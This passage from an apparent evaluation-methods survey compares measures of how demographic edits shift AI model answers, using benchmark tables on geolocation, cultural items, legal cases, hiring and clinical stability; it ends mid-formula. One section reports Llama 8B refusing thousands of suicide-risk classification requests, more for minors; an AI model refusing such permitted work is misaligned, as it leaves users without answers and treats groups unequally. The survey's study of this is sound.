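Reporting loss and gain separately reveals changes that cancel out in the accuracy gap. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked models 1,700 multiple-choice questions, then reversed the order of the options. Jev 1.14, a commercial model built to choose among supplied options, got 7 more questions right after the reversal, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol got 6 more. Accuracy barely changed for either model, but Jev lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, while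 GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 and gained 62. Jev's loss was 13 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It also switched from one wrong option to another on 176 questions, which count as neither loss nor gain.

The flip rate would include those 176 switches, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests in which a user disputes a model's answer. A single flip rate counts a model that corrects a mistake the same way as one that abandons a correct answer.

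The photo-location benchmark has a measure for each kind of change. Niccoli and colleagues link each of their seven racial categories to a list of countries, which they call its region. They count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same region as the true location, and define three rates for each inserted group:

POPI-Distraction = (in the true region, then outside it) / (originally in the true region)

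POPI-Help = (outside the true region, then in it) / (originally outside the true region)

POPI-Attack = (outside the inserted group's region, then in it) / (originally outside the inserted group's region)

POPI stands for Person-Origin Perturbation Indicators. POPI-Distraction is the loss and POPI-Help is the gain, but POPI-Attack doesn't use the true location. Here is how some possible changes would count under each measure when an East Asian woman appears in the Lisbon street.

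| Original prediction | Edited prediction | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Seoul | Distraction and Attack |
| Lisbon | Cairo | Distraction |
| São Paulo | Seoul | Attack |
| São Paulo | Madrid | Help |

POPI-Attack ignores correctness because it is meant to measure the direction in which predictions move. If the woman's appearance pulls predictions towards East Asia, a move from São Paulo to Seoul is as good evidence of that as a move from Lisbon to Seoul. Counting only predictions that were originally correct would discard the São Paulo move, and a weak model makes many such moves. The pull can even improve accuracy. If the street were in Tokyo and the model had first placed it in San Francisco, a move to Osaka would count towards both Help and Attack.

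But the regions are coarse. The one for the "White" category includes Portugal and Australia, so a model that placed the Lisbon street in Sydney would count as correct. POPI-Attack also includes moves that would have happened anyway. A model that guesses a new location every time will sometimes choose East Asia, and more often the regions it favours. Niccoli and colleagues checked that large regions weren't responsible for the results by giving them less weight, which raised POPI-Attack for one system from 29.3 to 33.7 percent. This corrects for region size but not for chance moves. To account for those, an evaluator could check how often predictions move to East Asia when the inserted person belongs to another group.

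Comparing groups on these rates also takes care, because each rate has its own denominator. Photographs that a model already places in East Asia are excluded from POPI-Attack for East Asian people but not for other groups. A model that places most photographs in Western countries will have fewer eligible photographs for white people than for other groups, and those may be unusual.

### Lucky guesses and self-selected questions

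Measuring loss only on originally correct answers tests each model on its own set of questions, so the losses of weak and strong models may not be comparable. Model A's loss covers 85 questions and Model B's covers 37, and the two sets may also differ in content and difficulty. If B can only recognize European streets, its loss measures the effect of the edit only on those streets. If B's correct answers are mostly to easy questions, its loss will understate its sensitivity to the edit.

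Lucky guesses have the opposite effect. Of Model B's 37 correct answers, 16 came from knowledge and 21 from luck. If the edit makes B lose its knowledge of 8 of the 16 known answers, and B guesses again wherever it doesn't know the answer, it guesses 2 of those 8 correctly and loses 6. It also loses about 16 of the 21 lucky answers, because a new guess is wrong three times in four. B therefore loses about 22 of its 37 correct answers, or 59 percent. Model A, which had only 5 lucky answers among its 85 correct ones, loses 19 percent.

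Now suppose the edit has no effect on Model B. B still loses the 16 lucky answers, a loss of 43 percent. That is more than twice the loss of Model A, which the edit did affect. Here low accuracy makes a model look more biased than it is, the opposite of what happens with the accuracy gap.

One remedy is to ask each original question several times and keep only those the model always gets right. With three independent attempts, Model B's lucky answers would fall from 21 to about 1. This works only if a guessing model guesses differently each time. When Song and colleagues gave twelve openly released models that imitate Jev the same question eight times, the models chose the same option every time on at least 91.9 percent of questions. When the options appeared in different orders, the models lost between 23.2 and 64.2 percent of their initially correct answers. Repeating the same input would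 not have revealed this sensitivity, so an evaluator should also vary something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

A stricter screen uses an edit that should change the answer. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tests how models represent positions in an image. Its main measure covers only questions that a model answers correctly for both the original image and a transformed version, such as a mirror image. A model that always answers "left" can't get both right, since mirroring swaps left and right. The researchers adopted this rule after their main runs so that questions the model got wrong would not lower the flip rate. Random guesses can still pass this screen, but fewer do than when only the original image is checked.

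An evaluator can give every model the same questions by keeping only those that all the models originally got right. Song and colleagues did this for Jev and six general-purpose language models, and four of the language models still kept more of their correct answers than Jev did. A shared set makes the denominators equal, but it doesn't remove lucky guesses. If Model A can answer every question that Model B can answer without guessing, and also without guessing, the two will share about 33 correct answers, and about half of them will still be lucky guesses for B. The weakest model also largely determines which questions remain, and those questions are likely to be easy.

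### Right under every version

Another measure is the share of inputs for which the model is right about the original and every edited version. With one edit per input, this is the "both right" share, about 69 percent for Model A and 15 percent for Model B if they guess afresh. It shows how often a user can rely on the model regardless of who is in the picture. It also works for questions like the one about the military draft, where the edit should change the answer.

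As a measure of bias, though, the share mixes the model's original accuracy with its sensitivity to the edit. It equals *a* × (1 − loss), so a score of 60 percent could come from a model that is right 60 percent of the time and never affected by the edit, or from one that is right 90 percent of the time and loses a third of its correct answers. A developer could raise the score by making the model better at the task without making it any less sensitive to race or gender.

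The score also falls as the number of versions rises. The photo-location benchmark has 28 edits of each scene. If a model were right 95 percent of the time on each version and its errors were independent, it would get the original and all 28 edits right for only 23 percent of scenes. In practice, errors tend to cluster on the same inputs. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated that if errors on film reviews had been independent, their models would have been consistent across all 24 prompt variations for only 33 to 54 percent of examples, far below the actual rates. Still, a score based on 28 edits isn't comparable with one based on two.

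A measure that requires right answers gives a model no credit for being consistently wrong. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines a model's probabilities for one ordering of the options with those for the reverse ordering. It reduced the number of questions on which answers changed by about a third, but partly because the model settled on the same wrong option each time. The flip rate would record only an improvement. The researchers sort the questions into stable and correct, stable and wrong, and changing, which shows that some of the improvement came from consistently wrong answers.

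### Changes that do not flip an answer

An edit can influence a model without changing its answer. If the probability a model gives to its original answer falls from 99 to 95 percent, the gap, the loss and the flip rate are all zero. To register the change, an evaluator can compare the odds of that answer before and after the edit. With *p* for the original probability and *q* for the edited one, the shift in log-odds is

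ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

When a model chooses between two options, the shift in log-odds is how far the edit reduced the original answer's lead in logits. If an edit cuts the lead by 2, the original answer's probability falls from 99.3 to 95.3 percent if the lead was 5, and from 73 to 27 percent if it was 1. Only the second answer flips, but the shift in log-odds is 2 both times. This makes the measure useful on easy questions, where flips are rare, and on questions with no correct answer.

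The lead strongly affects how often answers flip. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion on flips was about 40 percentage points larger when a model had been nearly undecided than when it had been certain. A flip rate therefore depends partly on how many close questions a test includes.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure with images edited so that the correct count changes, for example by giving an animal an unusual number of legs. It subtracts the model's score for the familiar count from its score for the new one, then measures how much that difference changes between the original and edited images. One small model, Qwen-3B, answered 138 of 197 original images correctly and gave the same answer for 131 of those after the edit. The shift in scores can show whether the edit had no influence on those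 131 answers or too little to change them, which the flip rate can't. A large shift is good in this test because the correct answer has changed, but it is a fault in a test where only the person's race or gender has changed and the answer should stay the same.

Probabilities are not always available, especially for commercial models, and different models' probabilities may not be comparable. If one model's scores are all twice as large as another's, every shift in log-odds is also twice as large, even though the two models always choose the same answers. Evaluators can avoid this by running each input repeatedly and counting how often an answer occurs, although that takes many runs if the answer almost never changes.

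Odds can also summarize a whole test. The odds ratio for accuracy is

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Unlike a ratio of rates, the odds ratio has the same size whether the evaluator counts right answers or wrong ones. In the hiring and healthcare comparisons above, it is about 4.7 for Qwen3-VL and 1.6 for Llama. But it doesn't correct for guessing. It is 2.1 for Model A and 1.3 for Model B, so B again looks less sensitive. With lucky guesses removed, the odds of knowing an answer fall by a factor of 2.25 for A and 2.19 for B, so the models look almost equally sensitive. This is because the odds ratio gives the near-doubling of A's unknown answers, from 20 to 36, as much weight as the halving of B's known ones. The chance-adjusted drop depends only on the known answers, so the choice between the two measures depends partly on what "equally sensitive" is taken to mean.

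### Comparing models of similar accuracy

An evaluator can look at how other models do instead of assuming a formula for how accuracy limits the gap. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 percent on a new set of photographs and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses almost three times as many points. To judge whether that is a bad result, an evaluator needs to know how models with 90 percent accuracy on the original set usually do on the new one.

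Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and fitted a trend to the 78 that had no special training for robustness. If β(*a*) is the accuracy that this trend predicts on the new photographs for a model with original accuracy *a*, then

effective robustness = *b* − β(*a*)

A positive result means the model did better than its original accuracy would suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models. They stretched the scale near zero and 100 percent, where accuracy has little room to fall or rise. For many pairs of image collections, a straight line then fitted the relationship between accuracy on one and accuracy on the other almost perfectly.

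But some tests have no usable trend. On images of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, classifiers with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. In other tests, the trend is not a straight line. Taori and colleagues included photographs chosen because one standard classifier got them wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored near chance on these photographs, while among stronger models accuracy rose rapidly with original accuracy, so a single line would have fit both groups poorly.

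Effective robustness doesn't remove the floor effect either. It is measured in percentage points, so the shortfall still shrinks when original accuracy is near chance. Suppose demographic edits remove 20 percent of a typical model's above-chance accuracy. Model A is then exactly on the trend, and Model B, which loses 50 percent, is 3.6 points below it. A model that also lost 50 percent but had A's original accuracy would be 18 points below the trend.

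Comparing models with a trend also makes typical behaviour the baseline, so if every model places more photographs in East Asia when an East Asian person appears, none will stand out. The result also depends on the comparison group. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows this for image classifiers trained to resist deliberate manipulation. On the standard ImageNet test, they were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, 9.5 points less than the median one, and 8.5 points less than ordinary classifiers of the same design.

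A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. On video frames, manipulation-resistant classifiers were on average 6.7 points above the trend, but those built on one common design were 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames than the ordinary version. They were above the trend because their original accuracy had fallen even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also require accuracy on the new images to improve.

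Fitting a trend takes dozens of models, and most tests with demographic edits include far fewer. A simpler option is to compare models that started with nearly the same accuracy. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with eight models that answer questions about videos. In every pair whose accuracies were within one point of each other, the model whose reasoning stayed closer to what was visible lost 4 to 7 percent less accuracy on unfamiliar data. Text models with similar accuracy can also differ in stability. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger one answered consistently on 78 percent of examples and the smaller one on 56 percent.

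Matching models by their accuracy on the original inputs has limits. Two models with equal accuracy may answer different questions correctly, and a very weak model may match only other weak models, whose accuracy also can't fall much when the inputs are edited.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it holds fixed | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, (*a* − *b*)/*a* | The number of correct answers the model started with | Chance is near zero, or the edit steers the model to wrong answers |
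| Chance-adjusted drop, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *g*) | Original accuracy above chance | The model starts well above chance and guesses when it doesn't know |
| Ratio of adverse rates | How common the adverse outcome is | Adverse outcomes are rare but there are enough to count; report it with the gap in points |
| Loss and gain | Whether the original answer was right | Paired answers are available and repeated, varied runs have screened out lucky guesses |
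| POPI-Attack | Whether the prediction was already in the inserted group's region | The suspected bias pulls answers in a known direction |
| Right under every version | The number of versions per input | Users need correct answers whoever is pictured, or the edit should change the answer |
| Odds ratio for accuracy | Which outcome the evaluator counts | Neither model is close to chance |
| Shift in log-odds | How large a lead the original answer had | Questions are easy or have no correct answer, and probabilities are available and comparable |
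| Effective robustness, *b* − β(*a*) | Original accuracy, through a trend across models | Dozens of comparable models have taken the same test |
| Matched comparison | Original accuracy, through the choice of models | Only a few models are available, but some have similar accuracy well above chance |

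## What published tests show about accuracy and sensitivity

Evaluators rarely report relative drops or compare equally accurate models, but many publish accuracy on both original and edited inputs, so readers can make these comparisons themselves. In recent tests on photographs, videos and text, there are several cases where low accuracy hides sensitivity to the edits. Some equally accurate models also lose very different amounts of accuracy when inputs are edited, which a floor effect can't explain.

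### The same predictions scored at five distances

Niccoli and colleagues tested seven main systems on their 329 original scenes and the 9,212 versions with a person added. GeoCLIP, Img2Loc and G3 are built to locate photographs. GeoCLIP matches a picture directly to coordinates, while the other two look up similar pictures first. The other four systems are general-purpose multimodal models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of predictions that fell within each distance of the true location, before and after the edit.

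| Model | Street (1 km) | City (25 km) | Region (200 km) | Country (750 km) | Continent (2,500 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 11.1 → 4.3 | 35.6 → 16.3 | 51.6 → 25.4 | 68.8 → 38.1 | 81.9 → 55.3 |
| Img2Loc | 8.2 → 2.2 | 28.0 → 7.5 | 37.0 → 11.8 | 53.1 → 21.8 | 70.3 → 37.5 |
| G3 | 16.6 → 3.6 | 45.8 → 13.3 | 55.7 → 19.0 | 70.3 → 30.7 | 81.6 → 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.9 → 0.7 | 5.5 → 5.2 | 15.5 → 12.9 | 41.1 → 31.3 | 64.7 → 51.5 |
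| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 5.5 → 4.6 | 12.8 → 9.7 | 34.7 → 23.4 | 58.0 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.2 → 2.6 | 24.2 → 19.2 | 38.5 → 30.0 | 62.7 → 49.6 | 79.3 → 65.3 |
| GLM-4.1V | 3.5 → 2.5 | 26.5 → 21.3 | 47.2 → 37.4 | 71.4 → 56.9 | 82.8 → 69.2 |

All five columns use the same predictions and differ only in tolerance. DeepSeek-VL loses 0.2 points at street level and 13.2 at continent level. Its original street-level score of 0.9 percent comes from three correct answers. A fourth would have added 0.3 points, more than the 0.2-point loss, so the street-level result can't show whether the inserted people affect the model.

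The effect of an edit, like accuracy, depends on how much distance error is allowed. If an edit moves a prediction by 300 kilometres, the answer may become wrong at region level but stay right at country level. This probably explains why G3's gap peaks at 39.6 points for countries and falls to 33.8 for continents, even though its original accuracy keeps rising. But at the shortest distances, the general-purpose models get so few answers right that their gaps must be small.

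Dividing by original accuracy changes how these four models compare.

| Model | Country: gap | Country: relative drop | Continent: gap | Continent: relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 14.5 points | 20% | 13.6 points | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL | 13.1 points | 21% | 14.0 points | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 9.8 points | 24% | 13.2 points | 20% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.3 points | 33% | 14.8 points | 26% |

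At country level, GLM-4.1V has the largest gap but loses the smallest share of its accuracy. At continent level, DeepSeek-VL has the smallest gap, but GLM-4.1V loses a smaller share of its accuracy. Subtracting chance accuracy widens this difference between the two models. If guessing the same continent every time were right for one scene in seven, DeepSeek-VL would have lost 26 percent of its above-chance accuracy and GLM-4.1V 20 percent.

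The smaller of these differences could be due to chance. Niccoli and colleagues report no confidence intervals because they expect almost no variation between runs. But a different set of 329 scenes would probably shift each gap by a point or two. That is enough to reverse DeepSeek-VL's 0.4-point lead over GLM-4.1V, and perhaps their order on relative drop. InternVL3.5's larger relative drop is harder to attribute to chance.

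The floor effect can also distort a comparison between two edited versions, such as versions made with and without an instruction to add clothes associated with the person's group. For Black people, that instruction lowered accuracy at region level by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-VL and 7.6 for GLM-4.1V. At continent level, where DeepSeek-VL started with many more correct answers, the drops were 8.0 and 8.5 points. Someone who saw only the region-level scores would conclude that clothing affects GLM-4.1V more than twice as much as DeepSeek-VL.

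### Larger gaps for less familiar cultures

If low accuracy were the main influence on the gap, the gap would be smallest on the hardest material. One way to check this is with MixCuBe, a 2025 benchmark that asks models which country an item of clothing, a dish or a festival is most associated with. It uses 495 photographs from Azerbaijan, South Korea, Myanmar, the United Kingdom and the United States. An image generator edited the people in each photograph to look African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian in turn. The table shows accuracy before and after the edits, averaged over the three kinds of item and the four edits.

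| Country | GPT-4o | GLM-4v-Plus | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 42% → 11% | 21% → 8% | 46% → 35% |
| South Korea | 100% → 99% | 92% → 84% | 100% → 93% |
| Myanmar | 64% → 53% | 27% → 18% | 74% → 65% |
| United Kingdom | 89% → 88% | 82% → 80% | 91% → 82% |
| United States | 72% → 72% | 92% → 90% | 83% → 83% |

Every model's gap is largest for Azerbaijan, then Myanmar, the two countries whose items the models generally recognized least well. Across the 15 combinations of country and model, gaps tend to shrink as original accuracy rises (rank correlation about −0.6). One likely reason is that the right answer has a large lead over the other answers for familiar items, such as Korean food, but a narrow one for items a model barely recognizes.

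The repainting itself may also have caused some of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on Azerbaijani clothing fell from 79 percent to between 21 and 29 percent, whichever group the people in the repainted images appeared to belong to.

The floor effect still distorts comparisons between models on the same country. On Azerbaijani items, GLM-4v-Plus and InternVL2.5 lost similar numbers of points, 13 and 11, but GLM-4v-Plus lost more than 60 percent of its original accuracy and InternVL2.5 lost less than a quarter. GPT-4o lost 31 points, more than twice as many as GLM-4v-Plus, though its relative drop of 73 percent was only modestly larger.

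Some of the scores are too low to support any comparison. GLM-4v-Plus correctly named the food in one of 33 photographs from Myanmar, and in none after any of the four edits. Its gap of 3 points and its relative drop of 100 percent both depend on that one photograph. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task fell from 33 to 22 percent. GLM-4v-Plus recognized no Azerbaijani food as Azerbaijani in the original photographs, so the edits could not lower its score there.

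Some gains and losses also offset each other in the average. GPT-4o identified 33 percent of Myanmar's festivals in the original photographs. Its accuracy rose to 48 percent when the people were edited to look East Asian, but was between 30 and 33 percent with the other three edits, so the average changed by only 2 points. With 33 photographs per category, the rise amounts to about five extra correct answers and may be partly luck.

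### Small disparities among the weakest models

Some researchers suspect, based on text-only tests, that more capable models are more sensitive to demographics. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on tasks from medicine, law, hiring and other fields. For the legal task, the models read 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted which articles of the European Convention the court had found violated. The score is macro-F1, which combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and gives each article equal weight.

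This test compares real groups of cases rather than edited versions of the same case. The table covers cases against eastern European states and cases against other European states. The "group disparity" is half the difference between a model's scores on the two groups.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Group disparity | Disparity as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 11% |
| Claude 4 | 58.6 | 9.0 | 15% |
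| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 10% |
| o4-mini | 52.6 | 10.6 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.0 | 6.2 | 13% |
| Llama 8B | 24.8 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Llama 3B | 14.2 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Llama 1B | 12.3 | 2.5 | 20% |

The three Llama models had the lowest scores and the smallest disparities. Mekky and colleagues also compared cases by the applicant's gender and age, and the pattern held on average. The Llama models' average disparities were between 1.3 and 1.7 points, compared with 5.0 to 6.9 for the four commercial models. The researchers suggest that better legal reasoning "may amplify sensitivity to demographic attributes".

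Most of that difference disappears when each disparity is divided by the model's score. In the table, Llama 1B, the weakest model, then matches o4-mini, which has the largest disparity in points. Averaged over all three attributes, the disparity is 5 to 12 percent of the score for the Llama models and 8 to 12 percent for the others. Llama 8B still has the smallest disparity, so the adjustment doesn't make every weak model look worse, but it leaves little evidence that legal skill increases sensitivity.

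The unadjusted disparities also affect Mekky and colleagues' overall ranking. The ranking converts each result to a fairness score between 0 and 1 and gives legal judgment triple weight because legal errors can do severe harm. The Llama models receive 0.75 to 0.78 for legal fairness, while no other model scores above 0.43. Being unable to do the legal task can therefore raise a model's overall fairness score.

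A test with medical exam questions shows the same problem without any demographic information. Mekky and colleagues added misleading cues to the questions, such as a false claim about what most people think. Averaged over seven kinds of cue, Claude 4 and Llama 3B both lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. That was a twentieth of Claude 4's original 86.3 percent, but about an eighth of Llama 3B's 35.7 percent. Llama 1B started at 24.1 percent and lost 5.9 points, or nearly a quarter of its accuracy. It may have lost more points than Claude 4, despite being so weak, because cues that favour a wrong answer can also override lucky guesses.

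Absolute and relative changes again rank the models differently on a task that involved sorting posts by suicide risk factors. Adding a person's gender, ethnicity or age lowered GPT-4.1's score of 42.5 by an average of 2.4 points and raised Llama 1B's score of 8.6 by 1.1 points. GPT-4.1's change is about twice as large in points, but Llama 1B's is about twice as large as a share of its score (13 percent against 6). A small rise from such a low score may mean only that the model got different posts wrong.

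### Equal accuracy, unequal losses

Low accuracy can't explain why models with similar starting accuracy lose very different amounts of it. In the photo-location test, GLM-4.1V, GeoCLIP and G3 started at 82.8, 81.9 and 81.6 percent at continent level, but lost 13.6, 26.6 and 33.8 points respectively. These differences are much larger than the choice of 329 scenes could produce.

Other pairs of models in the results started with similar accuracy but lost different amounts. Niccoli and colleagues also tested three larger general-purpose models, including a 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5. That version started at 71.1 percent and lost 15.7 points, while Img2Loc started at 70.3 percent and lost 32.8 points. At city level, GLM-4.1V started at 26.5 percent and lost 5.2 points, while Img2Loc started at 28.0 percent and lost 20.5 points.

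The specialist systems therefore appear to be more sensitive, as Niccoli and colleagues conclude. Their design may be part of the reason. Img2Loc and G3 look up similar pictures, so a person in the foreground could change which pictures they find. But GeoCLIP, which has no such step, also lost more accuracy than the general-purpose models. Masking tests suggest that about a third of GeoCLIP's loss comes from the person hiding part of the scene rather than from demographics.

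Tests with edited videos show a similar split, though the edits were not demographic. In *Ro-Bench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used generative models to change the style, objects or background of videos, then asked multiple-choice questions about what the videos showed. They describe VideoChat2 as relatively robust because its accuracy fell by 10.34 points, while LLaVA-Next's fell by 26.56. VideoChat2 started with slightly higher accuracy than LLaVA-Next, so a floor effect does not explain its smaller drop.

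| Model | Original accuracy | Edited accuracy | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3 | 76.8% | 64.1% | 12.7 points | 17% |
| VideoChat2 | 71.2% | 60.8% | 10.3 points | 15% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 70.4% | 54.4% | 16.1 points | 23% |
| VideoLLaVA | 70.1% | 56.0% | 14.1 points | 20% |
| LLaVA-Next | 70.0% | 43.4% | 26.6 points | 38% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 69.0% | 50.5% | 18.6 points | 27% |
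| VideoChat | 68.5% | 49.0% | 19.5 points | 28% |
| VideoChatGPT | 66.0% | 43.4% | 22.7 points | 34% |

VideoChat2 has both the smallest gap and the smallest relative drop, so the label is accurate for these edits, but it may not apply to edits of race or gender. Editing an object can also change the correct answer, so some of the losses may come from difficulty recognizing unusual content rather than from the influence of irrelevant details.

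Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of further training LLaVA-Next, which is more informative than comparing models that differ in many respects. Training on unedited videos raised the model's average original accuracy over the four tasks from 70.0 to 75.7 percent, but the gap grew slightly, from 26.6 to 29.2 points. (The paper's overall figure for original accuracy, 77.34, appears to repeat the score for one task.) Training with edited videos raised original accuracy to 79.1 percent and cut the gap to 4.8 points.

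Ordinary training made the model more accurate without making it less sensitive. Its relative drop stayed at about 38 percent after ordinary training, but fell to 6 percent when the training included edited videos. Those edits came from the same process as the ones in the test, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of edit.

A mental health task in the text-only tests is a more extreme case. Mekky and colleagues asked models to detect suicide risk in messages, first without demographic information and then with a stated gender, ethnicity or age. Llama 8B scored 59.8 on the neutral messages, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 62.7. The demographic details changed Llama 8B's score by an average of 14.6 points, but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 0.3. When the person was described as a minor, Llama 8B lost 34.7 points, more than half its score.

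Most of this loss came from refusals. Llama 8B refused to answer more than 9,900 times, and Llama 3B showed a similar pattern, with more than 6,200 refusals. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to inconsistent safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but note that refusing one group more often is a form of discrimination. The result shows sensitivity to a stated age, but not that the model rates the risk to minors differently when it answers.

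### Are weaker models more sensitive?

Some evaluations avoid the floor effect by using measures that don't depend on correct answers. Cohere (2025), a language model developer, had models summarize how well a résumé fitted a job, then changed the candidate's race or gender. It compared the summaries on features such as reading ease, subjectivity and how favourably they described the person. The bias score is the share of statistical tests that found a meaningful difference.

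Smaller models generally did worse. Changing the candidate's race made a difference in about 1 percent of tests for Command A, Cohere's large model, and about 4 percent for the much smaller Command R7B. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 also failed about 1 percent of these tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none. None of the large models showed significant gender bias, but two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, failed 1 to 5 percent of the gender tests.

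A floor effect can't produce this pattern because the summaries have no correct answer. But the failure rates are low, and not every small model did worse on every attribute. Ministral 8B, for example, was robust to changes of race. Model size is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. In addition, Cohere was comparing its own models with competitors' models.

Mekky and colleagues found larger differences when they asked models to accept or reject job applicants. They prepared 500 pairs of jobs and candidates, then added a gender and an ethnicity to each résumé. The flip rate was 37.0 percent for Llama 1B, 30.5 percent for Llama 3B and 19.3 percent for Llama 8B. For the four commercial models, it was between 9.1 and 11.2 percent.

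Acceptance rates account for a little of this difference. A model that accepts few candidates has fewer decisions to reverse, and Claude 4 accepted only 26 percent, while Llama 1B accepted 48 percent. If both had decided at random at those rates, their flip rates would have been about 39 and 50 percent. Llama 1B's actual flip rate was three-quarters of its random figure, and Claude 4's was less than a quarter. The three Llama models had nearly equal acceptance rates, so acceptance rates can't explain the improvement with size within that family.

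Noise could explain much more of the difference in flip rates. It can make a weak model look sensitive, as in a test by Mekky and colleagues, who changed the gender and ethnicity of the patients in 308 medical exam questions. The six combinations changed Llama 1B's accuracy by an average of 1.7 points, ignoring direction, and Claude 4's by 0.8. Llama 1B's original accuracy was 19 percent, about what guessing would give with five options. If it guessed afresh each time, chance alone would typically change its accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Llama 1B's larger average is therefore no evidence that it responds to the patient's gender or ethnicity.

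A wrong answer that matches the edit is better evidence of the edit's influence than a changed answer alone. Irawan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations on pictures of dishes, garments and instruments with a flag or landmark added. When a model named the wrong country, they checked whether it was the country of the flag or landmark, which a random guess among dozens of countries would rarely match. Across models and 11 parts of the world, lower accuracy went with a larger share of errors that matched (a correlation of −0.76).

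The correlation has other possible explanations, though. A model that follows a flag loses accuracy on the edited pictures, so sensitivity may be causing low accuracy rather than the reverse. Some of the flags and landmarks also came from neighbouring countries or countries with similar items, and a weak model might have named those countries without the edit. The result also may not apply to changes in a person's appearance, because a flag is a cultural cue in the scene.

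The photo-location results give limited support to the same view. Among the seven general-purpose models, including the three larger ones, those with higher original accuracy at continent level had smaller relative drops (a rank correlation of −0.93). But their gaps were all similar, between 12.8 and 15.7 points, and dividing similar gaps by accuracy almost guarantees that the most accurate models will have the smallest relative drops. The gaps themselves were only slightly smaller for the more accurate models.

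Comparing sizes within a family gives mixed results. When Qwen3-VL grew from 8 to 30 billion parameters, its relative drop fell from 18 to 15.5 percent at continent level and from 22 to 17 percent at region level. When InternVL3.5 grew from 8 to 38 billion, its relative drop fell from 26 to 22 percent at continent level but rose from 24 to 32 percent at region level. The smaller InternVL3.5 model placed only about 42 of the original scenes within 200 kilometres, so its region-level figure is uncertain. Niccoli and colleagues also caution that the larger models differ in training and image resolution as well as size.

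On balance, the evidence suggests that weaker models are often more sensitive than stronger ones of the same kind, though the relation is loose. This is clearest in the résumé tests and in the errors that follow flags, but neither rules out other causes. Weak models had smaller gaps in some tests, such as the legal cases and short distances on the map, but the difference mostly shrank or reversed when the gaps were compared with the models' original accuracy, or depended on a few answers. None of these tests shows that a weak model's small gap is good evidence of low sensitivity.

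High accuracy doesn't guarantee low sensitivity either. G3 and GLM-4.1V placed unedited photographs on the right continent almost equally well, but G3's accuracy fell by two and a half times as many points when a person was added. Differences in sensitivity between equally accurate models are larger and better established than any general trend between sensitivity and accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure each model's sensitivity directly.

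## Whether the demographic change caused the difference

Suppose an evaluator edits a photograph of a man to show a woman, and a model changes its answer. The change in apparent gender may be the reason, but the image editor may also have changed the clothes or the background, the model may be so fragile that almost any edit would have changed its answer, or the answer may vary from one run to the next. The flip rate counts changes from all four causes. The accuracy gap is also affected by all four, though some of the changes cancel out.

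Evaluators can begin to separate the causes by comparing different pairs of inputs. For example, they can include a control edit, a change about as large as the demographic edit that carries no demographic information and should not affect the answer.

| Comparison | What could change the answer |
|---|---|
| The original, run twice | Randomness |
| The original and a control edit | Randomness and general fragility |
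| The original and a demographic edit | Randomness, fragility, side effects of the edit, and the demographic attribute |
| Two demographic edits of the same original, showing different groups | The same four, except that side effects common to both edits largely drop out |

Randomness, fragility and side effects all matter more when a model is unsure. If two answers are nearly tied, a reworded sentence or a slightly darker background can change which one the model picks. These changes largely cancel out in the accuracy gap, so an uncertain model can have a small gap and a high flip rate.

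### Answers that change without an edit

The instability floor is the rate at which a model changes its answer when the same input is run again. *Instability Floors* measured it for language models acting as clinical agents. Each agent read 16 invented, written patient cases and made six yes-or-no decisions about each, such as whether to admit the patient or move them to intensive care. The researchers ran every case ten times on their main model without changing the wording, then compared each run with every other.

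The decisions differed in 8.7 percent of these comparisons. The rate was 2.2 percent for intensive care and 17.9 percent for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The models with the lowest and highest averages were both small, at about 4 billion parameters, so size did not predict stability.

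The main model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and varied on the other 21.

For a yes-or-no decision, the floor and the effect of an edit combine in a simple way. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to the original and *p*₁ the probability that it answers "yes" to the edited version. The answer flips if it goes from yes to no or from no to yes, so

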